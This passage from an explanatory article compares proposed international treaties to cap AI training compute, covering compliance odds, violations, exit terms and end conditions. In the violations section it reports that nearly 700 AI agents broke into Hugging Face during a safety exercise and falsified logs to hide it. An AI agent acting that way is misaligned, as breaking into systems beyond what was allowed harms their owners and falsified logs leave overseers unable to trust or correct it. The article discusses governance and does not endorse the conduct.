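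Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well as chips, although they dislike limiting science. Without such restrictions, a chip coalition could probably hold outsiders back for a few years. It would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other, since both would be members with their own chips.

### New governments and reluctant companies

An agreement can also fail because a member changes. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington has a 95% chance of keeping its word in any given year. The chance that Washington keeps its word for five years running is then 77%, and for ten years 60%.

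Whether a possible change of government in a rival state matters to Beijing depends on how easily Beijing could resume its own work. If it can restart at any time without much loss, it only needs confidence that its rival will comply for the coming year, but if it has dismantled factories or let its research teams disperse, it needs that confidence for the whole decade. States that expect their rivals' governments to change should therefore prefer forms of restraint that they can reverse, although these also make it easier to break out of the agreement.

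Even a treaty meant to be permanent may not last. The INF Treaty had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. The United States and Russia extended New START by five years shortly before it was due to expire, but Russia later suspended its participation.

A government must also control its companies. If the government is 95% likely to keep its promise, and each of five companies is independently 98% likely to obey, the chance of full compliance is 86%. A company that resists could secretly break the rules, move its staff to a country outside the agreement or lobby its government to leave. Finke warns that companies would also work hard to meet whatever condition ended the limits, even if AI had not become safe.

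Scher and colleagues rely partly on employees to expose such violations. Their draft would cancel contracts that forbid staff from reporting a breach and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, so a secret project would have to recruit from a small group, some of whom might fear the technology.

AI companies might not resist. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted an international agreement was feasible. If they meant it, their companies also face something like a Stag Hunt, and a government that bound all the companies at once would help them.

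### What two proposals would require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already proposed limiting the computing used to train AI, with principles borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more detailed. Finke assumes a similar limit but concentrates on how it should end.

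| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | The United States and China lead, and others join | NATO members and China |
| Response to violations | Sanctions, loss of AI hardware and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force | Mainly damage to the violator's reputation |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |

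**Entry into force.** An agreement that needs many countries to join before it takes effect can be delayed for decades, as the nuclear test ban has been. Scher and colleagues would give only the United States and China initial seats on an Executive Council, and other countries would join the coalition later. An earlier version, Article III of *If Anyone Builds It*, would have had the parties create a new international agency instead. An agreement is easier to start with two countries, but both would have to accept that others could keep working on AGI until they joined or gave in to pressure.

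The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that some models released by 2025 had already exceeded. It would require monitoring of smaller runs, down to 10^22. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under the treaty. They also describe a slower route that begins with joint declarations and shared information. The dialogue that Berkowitz reported in September 2026 is closer to these first steps than to the treaty.

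**Violations.** A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Five days may be too short for an honest answer, because a government whose company had lost control of its agents might not yet know what had happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

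If the explanation is inadequate, the Executive Council can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council acts by consensus, and even a challenge inspection needs its approval. The United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites, so the procedure is weakest against the two states that matter most.

For that case, the draft allows any party with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the Council, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. These actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. They mean the other parties don't have to catch up with a violator, but like MAIM they rely on threats that may not be credible and could start a war by mistake.

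MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, whoever built it. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. With c at 100, the threshold in the running example is 12%. Scher and colleagues want the option of using force mainly against governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them.

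**Exit.** The MIRI draft lets a state leave if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, a common condition in arms control treaties. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making advanced chips. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. A state would gain nothing by leaving to race if it obeyed these terms, but one determined to race would probably keep its chips, much as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

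The terms could also discourage states from joining, because a government that found its rival cheating would have to give up its own hardware to leave lawfully.

Finke's four-month notice period addresses a different danger, that a country outside the agreement might catch up while the members were still bound. Such a country would need at least about four months to build a large data centre. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. In the breakout example, the rival also took exactly four months to restart, so the notice would be just enough if the leaving state kept its word.

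Finke recognises that the five-year limit lets companies prepare for the agreement to lapse. Everyone would also know when the last round was coming, which is when a state in a Prisoner's Dilemma is most tempted to cheat. Scher and colleagues avoid a fixed end date, but the commitment they propose might last decades, which is a lot to ask of governments that may not trust each other's successors.

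### Knowing when to stop

None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. An AI agreement needs such a condition because most governments want the benefits of advanced AI eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the agreement in place until alignment research has years of proven success and there is a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Finke proposes setting up an organisation at the start to work out the conditions, which the members would then have to accept.

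Progress towards that goal could make the agreement less stable, because a smaller shared harm raises the confidence threshold. If safety research halved the harm in the running example, the states would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma while half the original danger remained.

The states may also disagree about how far the research has come, so that one wants to race while the other wants to continue the pause. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in both countries about the risks and the most promising remedies, which could reveal such a disagreement before it breaks the agreement.
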